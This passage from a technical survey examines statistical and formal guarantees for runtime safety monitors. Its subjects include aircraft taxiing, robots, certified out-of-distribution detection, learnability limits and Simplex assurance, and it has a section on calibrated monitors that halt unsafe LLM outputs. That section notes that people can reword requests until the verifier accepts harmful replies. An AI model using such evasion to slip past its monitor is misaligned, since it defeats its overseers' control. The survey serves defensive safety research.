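The probability that the whole run is safe is then at least 1 − 0.06 = 0.94. This is the worst case, in which every run contains a fault. If only a third of runs do, the chance of an undetected fault is at most 0.06/3 = 0.02 per run. Sinha and colleagues leave out the fault rate, so their bound holds however often faults occur. Both 0.06 and 0.02 are far too high for an airliner that taxis several times a day.

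### The term for changed conditions

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. P is the distribution of the true state, the estimate and the score at the first fault in the calibration runs. P′ is the distribution of the same three quantities in operation, for faults that no alarm preceded.

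Suppose the calibration faults all came from rain and snow, but in operation 10% of faults come from low sun shining into the lens. Suppose also that the autoencoder reconstructs the sun images well. The distance is then at most 0.1, which raises the bound from 0.06 to 0.16. If the monitor misses all the sun faults and 5% of the others, its true miss rate is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 = 14.5%. If all the faults in operation come from low sun, the distance can reach 1, and the bound no longer rules out any miss rate.

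This term shows where the guarantee weakens, but to compute it, engineers would need recorded faults from the new conditions, with the aircraft's true position for each. If they had those, they could calibrate on them and the term would disappear. The paper acknowledges that nobody can bound the distance tightly without further assumptions.

Sinha and colleagues recommend trial runs in the new place before deployment, for example when an aircraft trained on American runways is about to taxi in Europe. They claim that the distance is zero if the mix of environments does not change after the trials and the trials use the same controller with a perfect monitor, one with access to the true error. The controller must be the same because it determines where the aircraft is, and so what the camera records, when a fault occurs.

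This claim is slightly too strong. Suppose that in half of the faulty runs the score rises well before the fault, and in the other half it stays low. Alarms end the first group of runs early, so P′ contains only the low-scoring runs and differs from P, even though the weather is the same. The safety result still holds by a more direct argument. Each run is identical to the same run under a perfect monitor until the first alarm, so a fault can go undetected only if its score is also below the threshold in the perfect-monitor run, and calibration limits how often that happens.

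### What the simulator showed

In the main experiment, each run had a one-in-three chance of bad conditions. The conditions were darkness, motion blur, image noise, rain, rain with blur, snow on the tarmac, or falling snow with snow on the tarmac, at a severity from 1 to 5. They began 13 to 19 seconds into the run and worsened over 5 seconds. The aircraft travelled at about 5 metres per second and had to stay within 6 metres of the centre line. Calibration used 100 runs, compared with 40,000 labelled images for training the network. The test used 900 new runs.

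The measured miss rate was below the bound for every value of δ. The false-alarm rate, counted as stops in runs where the error never exceeded the limit, was close to zero for bounds as low as 5%. With the bound set at 10%, no aircraft left the runway. When the researchers simulated the stopped runs again without stopping the aircraft, more than 80% of them failed, so the other stops were unnecessary.

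The method can't return control to the network after an alarm, so a stopped aircraft stays stopped for the rest of the run. The model includes no other traffic, so an aircraft standing on an active runway counts as safe.

The odds of bad weather suggest that about 33 of the calibration runs contained a fault. If so, a 5% guarantee puts the threshold at the lowest score among those faults, and there is an 18% chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5%. This is still a useful result from so few runs, but it depends heavily on the one image with that lowest score.

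The test runs came from the same mix of weather as the calibration runs, so the experiment did not test the total variation term. The researchers compared their system with one that never intervenes, but not with the same autoencoder and a threshold tuned by hand. The experiment therefore shows that the bound holds in unchanged conditions, but not that calibration produces a better monitor than tuning by hand.

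*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) compares several ways of calibrating a warning system for a simulated quadcopter. It built the systems from 25 unsafe flights, repeated this 20 times, and tested each system on 500 flights. All the versions stayed within the promised miss rate, but the one that also used safe flights raised fewer false alarms. With 25 unsafe flights, the lowest miss rate that anyone can guarantee is 1/26, or 3.8%.

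### Whether a statistical guarantee is the most one can have

Bensalem and colleagues argue that statistical guarantees are the right goal for networks in general. They reject the "binary" view, in which engineers find the boundary of safe operation and then trust the system inside it. They think uncertainty about the environment makes a deterministic guarantee infeasible in practice, and that failures are too easy to find to expect a perfect network.

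They propose a monitor that, like the one by Wu and colleagues, keeps separate boxes of recorded activations for right and wrong answers. A statistical test bounds the error rate in each box. A second bound covers how reliably the monitor recognises whether a new input belongs to one of these boxes. They leave combining the two bounds for future work.

A tight bound on the error rate in each box takes a lot of data. If a box has 14 images and the network got all of them right, we can conclude only that the error rate is below about 19%, at 95% confidence. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 images without a mistake. The images should also be new, because the ones used to draw the box are inside it by construction.

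The exact checks described earlier contradict the claim that deterministic guarantees are infeasible. A Safety Net issues the table's advisory for every grid point, and the last layers of the Audi network satisfy the proved property for every image that passes the range check. Both guarantees are deterministic, and they hold even in an uncertain environment because they cover every accepted input, whatever its source.

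But these proofs cover properties that someone can write as a formula, such as agreement with a table. Bensalem and colleagues ask whether the network's answer matches the truth, and nobody has a formula for the truth about a camera image. Their position is convincing for that question. In the Audi study, the guarantee became statistical once it referred to real right bends. Similarly, Fallback-Safe MPC has a deterministic theorem about its controller, but only conformal calibration supports the claim that its monitor will detect a large error.

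### Robot monitors that bound only false alarms

Many recent robot monitors use the same ranking argument but calibrate on successful runs, because failures are scarce and expensive to record. This bounds the false alarms but not the missed alarms, which have to be measured. For example, *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) takes the highest smoothed score from each normal run of a two-armed robot and sets the threshold so that at most a share α of normal runs exceeds it. The paper warns that the guarantee does not strictly hold in deployment, because data from real robots are correlated over time and change with wear, sensor drift and operator behaviour.

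Other papers state similar limits, several of them for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements:

- In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the guarantee applies only to successful runs in familiar conditions.
- *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) found that scores on successful runs looked much the same for tasks absent from calibration. This suggests that the thresholds transfer, but it is an observation and not a guarantee.
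- *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) requires the test runs to come from the same distribution as the calibration runs.
- *SentryVLA* (2026) calibrates a score for a single proposed action. Its guarantee does not extend to a whole run, or to the action the robot selects from several candidates.

Small shortcuts in calibration can also raise the error rate. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) omits the correction for a finite number of calibration runs, so it calls its error level approximate. With 20 runs and a target of 5%, the uncorrected threshold is the 19th-lowest score, and a new normal run exceeds it with probability 2/21, or about 9.5%.

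Correlated images can also mislead a monitor that accumulates evidence. Koutsoukos's *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* ranks each new input against normal calibration data and combines the ranks into an evidence score. Because successive inputs are correlated, the score would keep growing even on normal inputs, so the method computes it over a short window and assumes that the inputs within the window are exchangeable. On a set of airport images from Boeing, with people as the unknown class, a detector built on such ranks reached an AUC of about 0.85, which means it ranked a known object as stranger than a person in about 15% of pairs.

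*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) bounds missed alarms. From each calibration run, it takes the score of the hardest-to-detect moment among those the monitor should have flagged. With the chosen probability, a threshold set from these scores catches every such moment in a new run, whereas Fallback-Safe MPC guarantees catching only the first. This guarantee also requires the new run to be exchangeable with the calibration runs.

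A system can also change its own conditions. In *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), several agents adjust their safety margins, which changes how they move and can invalidate the calibration behind those margins. The paper adds an allowance for the resulting change in the scores, following a method for data that an adversary has altered. This requires designers to bound how far the scores will move, which they may be able to do for their own controller but is much harder for weather that nobody has recorded.

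### Language models with a calibrated alarm

Calibrated alarms are also used with large language models, but there no verified property covers the accepted outputs. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) run a second model, the verifier, while the first one writes. At each step the verifier estimates the probability that the text so far is safe or correct, and the monitor raises an alarm as soon as this probability falls below a threshold. The system can then stop generating or send the text to a person.

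The counting rule described above sets the threshold. To limit false alarms to 5% with 99 safe calibration texts, the monitor may flag at most four of them, since (4 + 1)/100 = 0.05. The limit again holds on average over calibration sets. A stricter version meets it with a chosen confidence, but uses a lower threshold and catches fewer bad texts. With unsafe examples, the same method can limit missed alarms instead.

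The monitor was tested on mathematics problems, using one model that solved 90% of them and another that solved 26%. Its false-alarm rate stayed within the limit, and it flagged wrong solutions about halfway through on average. A more complicated method, which accumulates evidence over the steps, caught more of the wrong solutions but caught them much later. One version of that method also exceeded its false-alarm limit on the weaker model.

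They then tested the monitor on harmful text. With a verifier trained for that kind of text, it caught nearly all the harmful outputs. On conversations in which people deliberately tried to provoke harmful answers, a general-purpose verifier caught fewer than 80% of the harmful outputs. The false-alarm rate was within its limit in both tests.

Both limits hold only if the calibration texts are exchangeable with those in use. People who want harmful answers can break this assumption by rewording a request until the verifier accepts the reply. Schirmer and colleagues list the verifier's weakness against such attacks as a limitation of their method. They also tested a signal that takes less compute, replacing the verifier with the writing model's own confidence in its words. At a false-alarm limit of about 30%, the share of wrong solutions caught fell from over 90% to about 50%.

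## What can be proved about the detector itself

Conformal calibration limits missed alarms only while new faults resemble the recorded ones. Some researchers have instead tried to verify the monitor, which is itself a program and often a neural network. Their theorems hold only near certain inputs or within a given model, and results from learning theory rule out a general theorem.

### Small changes that must not raise an alarm

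*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) was motivated by false alarms from a monitor that stored the on-off patterns of neurons on training images. The monitored network computed waypoints from camera images on a laboratory race track, and small changes in lighting over the day could be enough to produce a new pattern. Adding patterns from validation images did not solve the problem.

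Cheng's monitor therefore stores every pattern that a small change to a training image could produce. The designer picks an earlier layer and a limit Δ. Interval arithmetic gives the range each monitored neuron can reach when every value in the earlier layer moves by up to Δ. For example, suppose a neuron computes 2a − b and counts as on when the result is above zero. A training image with a = 0.5 and b = 0.9 gives 0.1, so the neuron is on. With Δ = 0.1, the result can be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.4, so the monitor accepts both states. A monitor that records ranges instead of patterns widens each range in the same way.

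The theorem is that an input never triggers a warning if all its values at the earlier layer lie within Δ of those of some training image. This limits false alarms, but not missed alarms. The new monitor accepts everything the old one accepted and more, so it misses at least as many unusual inputs, and possibly many more. If 20 neurons in a layer of 40 could be either on or off, a single training image adds about a million patterns. Some of these can't result from any change within Δ, because interval arithmetic overestimates the ranges of the neurons' values.

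On the race track, the share of ordinary images that triggered a warning fell from 0.62% to 0.125%. At ten images a second, that is a drop from 223 false warnings an hour to 45. Cheng reports that the monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before, but this is a measured result that the theorem doesn't guarantee. Some other monitors in the experiment had no false alarms but hardly ever raised a warning.

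### Certified low confidence around unusual images

A simple monitor accepts an image when the classifier's confidence, the highest probability it gives to any label, is high. This can work better if the classifier is also trained to give every label the same probability on millions of unrelated images. But tiny changes to an unrelated image can raise the confidence again. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, tested a classifier trained this way on CIFAR-10 photographs. Its confidence separated these from pictures of house numbers with an AUC of 97.6%. After an attack that changed each pixel in the house-number pictures by at most 1% of its range, the AUC was 3.7%.

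To prevent this, they compute an upper limit on the confidence for all images within a distance ε of a given one, meaning that no pixel differs by more than ε on a scale from 0 to 1. They use interval arithmetic to limit how far the score of one label can exceed the score of another. If there are ten labels and no score can exceed another by more than 0.5, the confidence is at most 1/(1 + 9·e^−0.5), or 15.5%, compared with 10% if all labels were equally probable. Training then lowers this limit on unrelated images. For a photograph of a chimpanzee, which is not a CIFAR-10 class, the limit is 22.7% for every image within 0.01.

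The certified AUC in the table uses these limits in place of the actual confidence on unusual images. It is a lower bound on the AUC after the worst possible change to every unusual image.

| Classifier trained on | Unusual images | ε | AUC, images unchanged | Certified AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Clothing | 0.3 | 100.0% | 78.0% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Handwritten letters | 0.3 | 99.0% | 3.3% |
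| House numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.03 | 99.7% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.01 | 85.6% | 42.3% |

The 3.3% for letters is a lower bound on the worst-case AUC. The strongest attack the researchers tried reduced the AUC to 53.8%, so the true worst case is between these two values.

A high certified AUC also limits missed alarms at a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold accepts 95% of the house numbers and a share q of the altered photographs. Every pair of a rejected house number and an accepted photograph is in the wrong order, and such pairs make up 0.05 × q of all pairs. This share cannot exceed 1 − AUC, so with a certified AUC of 98.1%, q is at most 0.019/0.05, or 38%. The other three rows have certified AUCs of 95% or less, for which the calculation gives no limit.

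Certification barely reduced accuracy. The CIFAR-10 classifier in the table correctly labelled 90.1% of ordinary images, the same as a normally trained one. The best comparable classifier with certified labels around *ordinary* images reached 71.2%. Certifying unusual images is easier because the classifier only has to be uncertain about them, not label them correctly.

*Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) combines two networks. One estimates the probability p that an image is ordinary, and is small enough for interval arithmetic to bound its output. The other is large and classifies the image. The combined probability for each label is p times the large network's probability plus (1 − p)/K, where K is the number of labels. The confidence never exceeds 1/K + p·(K − 1)/K, whatever the large network outputs.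 With ten labels and a certified p of at most 0.2, the confidence is at most 28%.

This let them certify a classifier of normal-resolution animal photographs that had 97.25% accuracy. With ε = 0.01, the certified AUCs for distinguishing these photographs from other images were 57.5% for flowers, 67.4% for aircraft and 65.7% for cars. They also fixed a known fault of ReLU networks, which almost always become more confident as pixel values grow towards infinity. Under a condition that held in every case they checked, the combined classifier's confidence instead falls to 1/K, where K is the number of classes.

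For the house numbers, the calculation above gives a useful limit on the share of altered images that pass the 95% threshold. Meinke and colleagues write that such limits are beyond all current methods, but that is true only of the photographs they tested.

All these certificates cover neighbourhoods of unusual images that the researchers already had. The certified AUC was also high on datasets not used in training, but this is a measured result that proves nothing about other datasets. In operation, nobody knows whether an image with high confidence is an altered version of an unusual one, so nobody can certify it. The certificates also don't cover an unusual image that lies far from every tested one, such as a road in a sandstorm.

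### Missed alarms relative to a model

Some dangers can be detected only from a sequence of observations. Van der Maas and Junges (2025) verify monitors for such sequences in *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, covering both missed and false alarms. A hidden Markov model describes a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities, and the monitor receives only an observation from each state.

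In their example, a car starts on a dry road. In the next step it is on ice with probability 0.9 and off the road with probability 0.1. From ice, it returns to a dry stretch with probability 0.5, stays on ice with probability 0.25 and leaves the road with probability 0.25. A car that has left the road stays off it. The sensor reports "icy" whether the car is on ice or off the road.

After the observations "dry, icy", the car is off the road with probability 10%. After "dry, icy, icy" there are three possibilities:

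- It is still on ice (0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225).
- It left the road in the last step (0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225).
- It left the road in the step before (0.1).

The probability that the car is off the road is therefore 0.325/0.55, or 59%. A sequence counts as unsafe if this probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 25%, a monitor that raises an alarm after two icy observations in a row is correct for sequences of up to three observations. This monitor is a small state machine that needs no probability calculations while the car drives.

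To verify a monitor, the researchers search for an unsafe sequence of observations on which it raises no alarm. They turn this search into a problem that an existing tool, PAYNT, can solve. The tool chooses a sequence and simulates the model, restarting the simulation whenever the model produces a different observation. In the example, an attempt matches "dry, icy, icy" with probability 0.55, and matches it and ends off the road with probability 0.325. Repeated attempts eventually end off the road with probability 0.325/0.55, or about 59%, which is the risk of the sequence. If no sequence without an alarm has a risk above the threshold, the monitor has no missed alarms. A similar search checks for false alarms.

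For a refuelling model with 132 states, the tool checked a monitor on about 10^22 sequences of up to ten observations in 6 seconds. But the problem is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case, and checking longer sequences can be very slow. For the three-state car, a check for false alarms took less than a second at ten observations and 21 minutes at 25.

Van der Maas and Junges also use the check to build monitors. A learning algorithm proposes a monitor, the tool returns a sequence that the monitor gets wrong, and the algorithm corrects the monitor until no such sequence remains. For comparison, they built monitors with the same algorithm but replaced the check with tests on up to 100,000 random sequences. In 6 of 38 cases, the resulting monitor missed alarms.

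"Missed alarm" has a narrower meaning in this theorem than in the rest of the literature. After "dry, icy" the correct monitor raises no alarm, although the car is off the road one time in ten, and the theorem does not count this as a missed alarm. The theorem also assumes that the probabilities in the model are correct. If ice on the real road is more slippery than in the model, the monitor can miss unsafe sequences, so the system would need a separate check on the model, like those that ModelPlex derives from a safety proof.

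### When a detector can be learned at all

The hidden Markov model contains the dangerous states, but a detector for unusual images usually has only ordinary training data. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study when such data is enough to learn a detector.

Learnability is defined for a set H of possible detectors and a family of situations. Each situation has a distribution of ordinary inputs, a distribution of unusual ones, and a share α of unusual inputs in operation. Detection is learnable if some algorithm, given n ordinary examples, produces a detector whose expected error is at most ε(n) above that of the best detector in H. The bound ε(n) must shrink to zero as n grows and be the same for every situation in the family.

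If the family contains all situations, detection is not learnable for any H that offers a real choice between accepting and rejecting. The proof rests on a simple condition. The algorithm never sees unusual inputs, so its detector can't depend on α. To be nearly optimal for every α, one detector has to be nearly optimal on ordinary inputs alone and on unusual inputs alone. The lowest possible error on the mixture must then equal the weighted sum of the two lowest errors:

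lowest error on the mixture = (1 − α) × lowest error on ordinary inputs + α × lowest error on unusual inputs

This fails when the two distributions overlap. Suppose a certain kind of foggy image makes up 20% of the ordinary inputs and 50% of the unusual ones, and α is 0.5. A detector that accepts everything makes no errors on ordinary inputs, and one that rejects everything makes none on unusual inputs, so the right-hand side is zero. But every detector must accept or reject the foggy images, so it is wrong on at least 0.5 × 20% = 10% of the mixture.

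Fang and colleagues then show that, even without overlap, detection is not learnable if H has three properties typical of neural networks: its VC dimension (the largest number of inputs that the functions in H can label in every possible way) is finite, every input is rejected by some detector in H, and there is no limit on how many inputs a detector in H can accept.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that dropping the restrictions on H does not help, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. The reason is that different situations can produce the same training data. For example, ordinary inputs might be numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, or they might be a million scattered points in that range, with the unusual inputs in the gaps between them. A hundred training examples will almost certainly look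 alike in both situations. A detector that accepts inputs in the gaps is wrong in the second situation, and one that rejects them is wrong in the first. With more training data, the same problem arises when there are more scattered points.

Extra assumptions make detection possible. The table gives Garov and Chaudhuri's results for situations without overlap.

| Additional assumption | Learnable? |
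|---|---|
| None | No |
| Ordinary and unusual inputs are more than a known distance τ apart | Yes |
| One of the two distributions has a smooth density, with known limits on how fast it changes | Yes |
| The region of ordinary inputs is convex | No, in two or more dimensions |
| The region is convex and the ordinary inputs have a density | Yes, but nobody can say in advance how many examples it will take |

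In the second and third rows, the number of examples can be fixed in advance if the region of ordinary inputs has a known maximum size.

The detector for the second row accepts only inputs that lie within τ of a training example. Unusual inputs are further than τ from every ordinary one, so the detector has no missed alarms, and too little data only causes false alarms.

The difficulty is the amount of data required. Dividing a square with sides of length 1 into cells with sides of 0.1 gives 100 cells, and one training example in each is enough. Dividing the space of 28 × 28 pixel pictures the same way gives 10^784 cells. Real pictures occupy only a tiny part of this space, so fewer examples would do, but nobody knows how many. It's also unclear why pictures of a road in permitted light rain and in forbidden heavy rain should be a fixed distance apart. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors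 may work in practice because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties like these. If so, good benchmark results don't transfer to conditions where those properties are absent. Fang and colleagues similarly advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

### Detecting deliberate changes

An attacker can also alter an ordinary image slightly so that the network mislabels it. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a detector robust to changes up to a distance ε can be turned into a classifier robust up to ε/2. Detecting such images is therefore not much easier than labelling them correctly, even though the detector only has to reject them.

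A detector is robust on an image if it accepts the image with the right label and rejects every image within ε that the network would mislabel. Suppose the detector is robust on an image x, and an attacker moves x by at most ε/2, to x′. The new classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts, and outputs that image's label. The search always succeeds because the detector accepts x, which is within ε/2 of x′. Any image it finds is within ε of x, and the detector accepted it, so its label is right. If the detector is robust on 80% of test images at ε, the classifier is therefore right on at least 80% of them under any attack of size up to ε/2.

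Tramèr used this to check 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results imply a classifier far more robust than any that researchers had built after years of work. Those claims are probably wrong, and stronger attacks would probably defeat the detectors.

A fast robust detector could exist even if no fast robust classifier does, because the classifier produced by the reduction has to search so many images for each answer that nobody could run it. But the reduction needs no additional training data, so if the available images are too few to determine a robust classifier at ε/2, even with unlimited computing time, they are also too few for a robust detector at ε.

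The result covers small changes to ordinary images, not fog or unfamiliar objects. It doesn't contradict the certificates of Bitterwolf and colleagues, which cover small changes to images that were already unusual.

### Learners that may refuse to answer

The impossibility results apply to detectors that must separate ordinary from unusual inputs without having seen the unusual ones. In another line of theory, the learner also receives a batch of unlabelled inputs collected during operation, and it has to decide only whether its training data determine their labels.

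In 2020, Shafi Goldwasser, Adam Tauman Kalai, Yael Tauman Kalai and Omar Montasser proved a general guarantee of this kind. Their learner gets n labelled training examples and n unlabelled test inputs, which an attacker may choose freely. It labels some of the test inputs and abstains on the rest. The theorem assumes that the correct labelling rule belongs to a known class with VC dimension d. With high probability, two quantities are then at most about √(d/n), apart from logarithmic factors:

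- the share of the test inputs that the learner labels wrongly
- the share of inputs from the training distribution on which it would abstain.

This limits both missed alarms and false alarms, without any assumption about the test inputs. The first share is measured over all test inputs, not only those the learner labels. If the learner abstains on 99% of a batch, wrong labels on 1% of the batch could mean that every label it gave was wrong.

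The learner abstains where rules that fit the training data disagree on the test inputs. For example, suppose the training inputs are numbers from 0 to 10, labelled "no" below 4 and "yes" from 4 upwards. If the assumed class of rules contains only those of the form "yes above some value", all the rules that fit agree on the input 20, and the learner answers "yes" although it has never seen such a large number. If the class contains intervals, the "yes" region could end anywhere above 10, so the learner abstains. Whether it accepts 20 depends on the assumed class, not on how unusual 20 is. If the true rule is an interval but the designers assumed a single cut-off, the guarantee no longer holds.

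In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023), the learner accepts or rejects a whole batch of inputs rather than each input separately. If it accepts, then with high probability its classifier has an error of at most ε on the distribution the batch came from, whatever that distribution is. If the batch and the training inputs have the same distribution, the learner must accept with high probability. This limits false alarms only when the distribution has not changed, so the learner may reject a batch after a harmless change.

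The goal is to find algorithms that run in a reasonable time, which so far exist only for simple classes. The main class is halfspaces, which label an input by which side of a plane it lies on, with training inputs that follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve in many dimensions). The paper also covers intersections of halfspaces and decision trees. The guarantees are simplest when one rule in the class fits both the training data and the new data perfectly. Otherwise the error can be larger, depending on how badly the best single rule fits both.

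For planes through the origin, the training data determine the plane's direction up to a small error. For each input in the batch, the learner checks whether two planes within that error would give different labels, and it rejects the batch if this happens for more than 3ε/4 of the inputs. In two dimensions, suppose the direction is known to within 1 degree and ε is 2%, so the limit is 1.5%. If the inputs are spread evenly in all directions, the planes disagree on about 4 degrees out of 360, or 1.1% of the inputs, and the learner accepts. If the inputs cluster near the boundary and the planes disagree on 10% of them, it rejects. The true plane is within the error, so the classifier can be wrong only on inputs where the planes disagree, which make up at most 3ε/4 of an accepted batch.

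Two later papers extend these results. *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (2024) gives faster algorithms for regions bounded by several planes, and proves limits on how fast a broad family of algorithms can be. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) covers planes that need not pass through the origin, with labels that are sometimes wrong. Its learner tests whether the training data satisfy the guarantee's assumptions, not whether the data seen in operation differ from the training data.

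None of these learners could yet replace a monitor in a vehicle. They need a batch of independent inputs before they answer, but a car has to decide about each image as it arrives. Its images are also not independent. Large classes need a lot of data as well. For intervals, d is 2, so getting √(d/n) down to 1% takes about 20,000 examples. The VC dimension of a neural network is usually at least about as large as its number of parameters, so a network with a million parameters would need around 10 billion labelled images.

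## Runtime assurance when the monitor makes errors

Every monitor used on real roads makes some errors, and the theorems about detectors do not eliminate them. The vehicle may still be safe, because a single wrong decision rarely causes a crash and the monitor checks again a fraction of a second later. The safety of a whole mission depends on how closely the errors follow one another and how much room the vehicle has when they begin.

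### How many wrong decisions a car can survive

Nigam and Talcott (2023), in *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*, analyse Simplex systems in which the monitor assesses risk at fixed intervals, which are 0.1 seconds in all their experiments. They classify every situation as "safer", "safe", "unsafe" or "bad". The untrusted controller drives only at "safer". At "safe" the other controller takes over, and the system may pass through "unsafe" on its way back to "safer" but must never reach "bad".

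For a car that follows another, the levels come from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published rule for the smallest safe gap. The rule assumes that the leader brakes as hard as it can while the follower keeps accelerating for a reaction time r before it brakes too:

d(r) = v·r + a·r²/2 + (v + a·r)²/(2b) − w²/(2c)

Here v is the follower's speed, a its highest acceleration and b its braking rate, while w and c are the leader's speed and braking rate. The first two terms are the distance the follower covers during the reaction time, the third is its braking distance and the last is the leader's. (The paper prints the last term with the opposite sign, which would make a moving leader more dangerous than a parked car.)

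Suppose both cars drive at 30 metres per second, the follower can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, and both can brake at 8.

| Level | Definition | Gap in this example | Cycles the monitor may misjudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | At least d(0.3) | 11.4 m or more | 2 |
| Safe | From d(0.2) to d(0.3) | 7.6 to 11.4 m | 1 |
| Unsafe | From d(0.1) to d(0.2) | 3.8 to 7.6 m | 0 |
| Bad | Less than d(0.1) | Under 3.8 m | The rule is already broken |

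The last column follows from how Nigam and Talcott define the levels, so it needs no separate proof. At 11.4 metres the follower can wait 0.3 seconds, or three cycles, before braking and still avoid a crash. A correct decision takes one cycle to take effect, which leaves two cycles for wrong decisions.

These errors can cause harm even when they are not consecutive. While both cars brake fully at the same rate, the follower's spare distance stays constant, so a correct decision does not restore the distance a wrong one used up. Three wrong decisions with correct ones in between use up as much distance as three in a row. If the leader keeps its speed instead, each cycle of full braking by the follower restores about 3 metres, and the tolerance for errors soon recovers.

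Nigam and Talcott prove that the switching itself works, which requires two properties. First, the interval between checks must be short enough that the car can't enter and leave a bad situation between two of them. Second, once the car reaches the level "safe", the safe controller must bring it back to "safer" within a fixed number of cycles without passing through "bad". They show that verifying one such recovery is enough, because the result extends to runs of any length if the first property holds and the car can't jump past the level "safe" between checks. A solver then searches all the speeds and accelerations in a stated range for a counterexample.

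For the following car, the solver proved both properties when the leader brakes at no more than 2 metres per second squared. When the leader brakes at 5 or 8, the solver had neither proved nor disproved the first property after an hour. The table above assumes 8, so its arithmetic is correct, but nobody has fully verified the system it describes.

In another test, a car with a faulty sensor approached a pedestrian crossing. The sensor's error in the pedestrian's position could be up to a fixed share of the distance. With shares of 10% and 12.5%, the car always returned to "safer" within five cycles, but with 33% and 50% it did not. The guarantee at 10% and 12.5% holds for every pattern of errors within the limit, even if the sensor is wrong in every cycle. It does not cover a detector that misses the pedestrian completely, as learned detectors sometimes do.

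### From error rates to a whole mission

A guarantee that assumes at most two wrong decisions helps only if someone can show that the monitor never makes more. For a learned monitor, designers usually have measured error rates instead of such a proof. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) describes a 2026 model by Kaczmarek that treats the monitor as an unreliable sensor. The model uses the measured miss rate, the measured false-alarm rate and the distribution of detection delays to bound the risk of failure over a limited time.

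A simple bound with these ingredients shows how they interact. Suppose dangerous situations arise λ times an hour. The monitor misses a share m of them and detects a share s too late. It also raises F false alarms an hour, and the fallback fails in a share f of its uses. Then

P(failure within T hours) ≤ T × [λ(m + s) + (λ + F)·f]

This is similar to the earlier bound for a single input, but it counts late alarms as well as missed ones. With one dangerous situation every ten hours, m = 1%, s = 2%, one false alarm an hour and f = 0.0001, the bound is 0.1 × 0.03 + 1.1 × 0.0001 = 0.0031 an hour. About two-thirds of that comes from correct but late alarms.

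The bound needs to know how often danger arises, which depends on how the network drives. A draft paper of September 2026 removes this dependence. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider any program that proposes actions, such as a trained network or a language model. Before each decision, the monitor computes the set of actions that it certifies as safe, meaning that they break no safety requirement and leave the fallback able to recover. If the proposed action is in the set, the system carries it out, and otherwise the fallback takes over. Because the monitor has only incomplete or noisy observations, it may certify an action that is in fact dangerous. Two quantities describe the risk:

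- The per-step risk level αₜ is an upper limit on the probability that the set at step t contains a dangerous action. It has to hold after every possible history of observations and for every proposing program, even one that knows the true state.
- The design-time residual risk η is an upper limit on the probability that the safety case itself fails, for example because the fallback can't recover from a state where the designers thought it could.

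Wan and colleagues prove that

P(safety violation within T steps) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η

The proof assumes that the safety case holds and no certified set contains a dangerous action. Then at every step the system either carries out a safe action or starts a fallback that works. A violation therefore requires at least one of the T + 1 failures, and the probability of that is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the failures are independent. The theorem also requires that the program can reach the motors and brakes only through the monitor.

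At ten decisions a second, an hour has 36,000 steps. If the monitor has a 1 in 100,000 risk of certifying a dangerous action at each step, the risks sum to 0.36 over the hour, and with η = 0.001 the bound on the probability of a violation is 0.361. Even without summing, the probability of at least one such error during the hour is 1 − 0.99999^36,000, or 30%, if the errors are independent. After 100,000 steps, or about 2 hours and 47 minutes, the sum reaches 1 and the bound no longer gives any guarantee.

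The risk per step would have to be about 3 in 100 million to bring the sum for one hour down to 0.001. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing would take about 3,000 hours of independent operation without an error. The actual risk may be much lower than the bound, because a well-trained network seldom proposes the dangerous action that the monitor wrongly certified. The bound doesn't reflect this because the theorem has to cover the worst possible network.

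In return, engineers can retrain or replace the network without a new safety argument, and a worse network only sends the system to its fallback more often. But Wan and colleagues do not explain how to compute the safe actions or obtain η, and they report no experiments. Requiring η to hold for every possible network is also demanding, because the fallback has to handle any state that a bad network could reach within the certified limits.

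### Avoiding the sum over steps

The paper offers a second version that does not count the monitor's uncertainty again at every step. The monitor keeps a region of states that, with probability at least 1 − Γ, contains the true state at every step of the mission. It certifies only actions that are safe from every state in that region. If a fixed calculation does this without error, the bound is Γ + η for any number of steps, so Γ = η = 0.001 gives 0.002. If the state is known exactly, Γ is zero and the bound is η, which is the classical Simplex guarantee.

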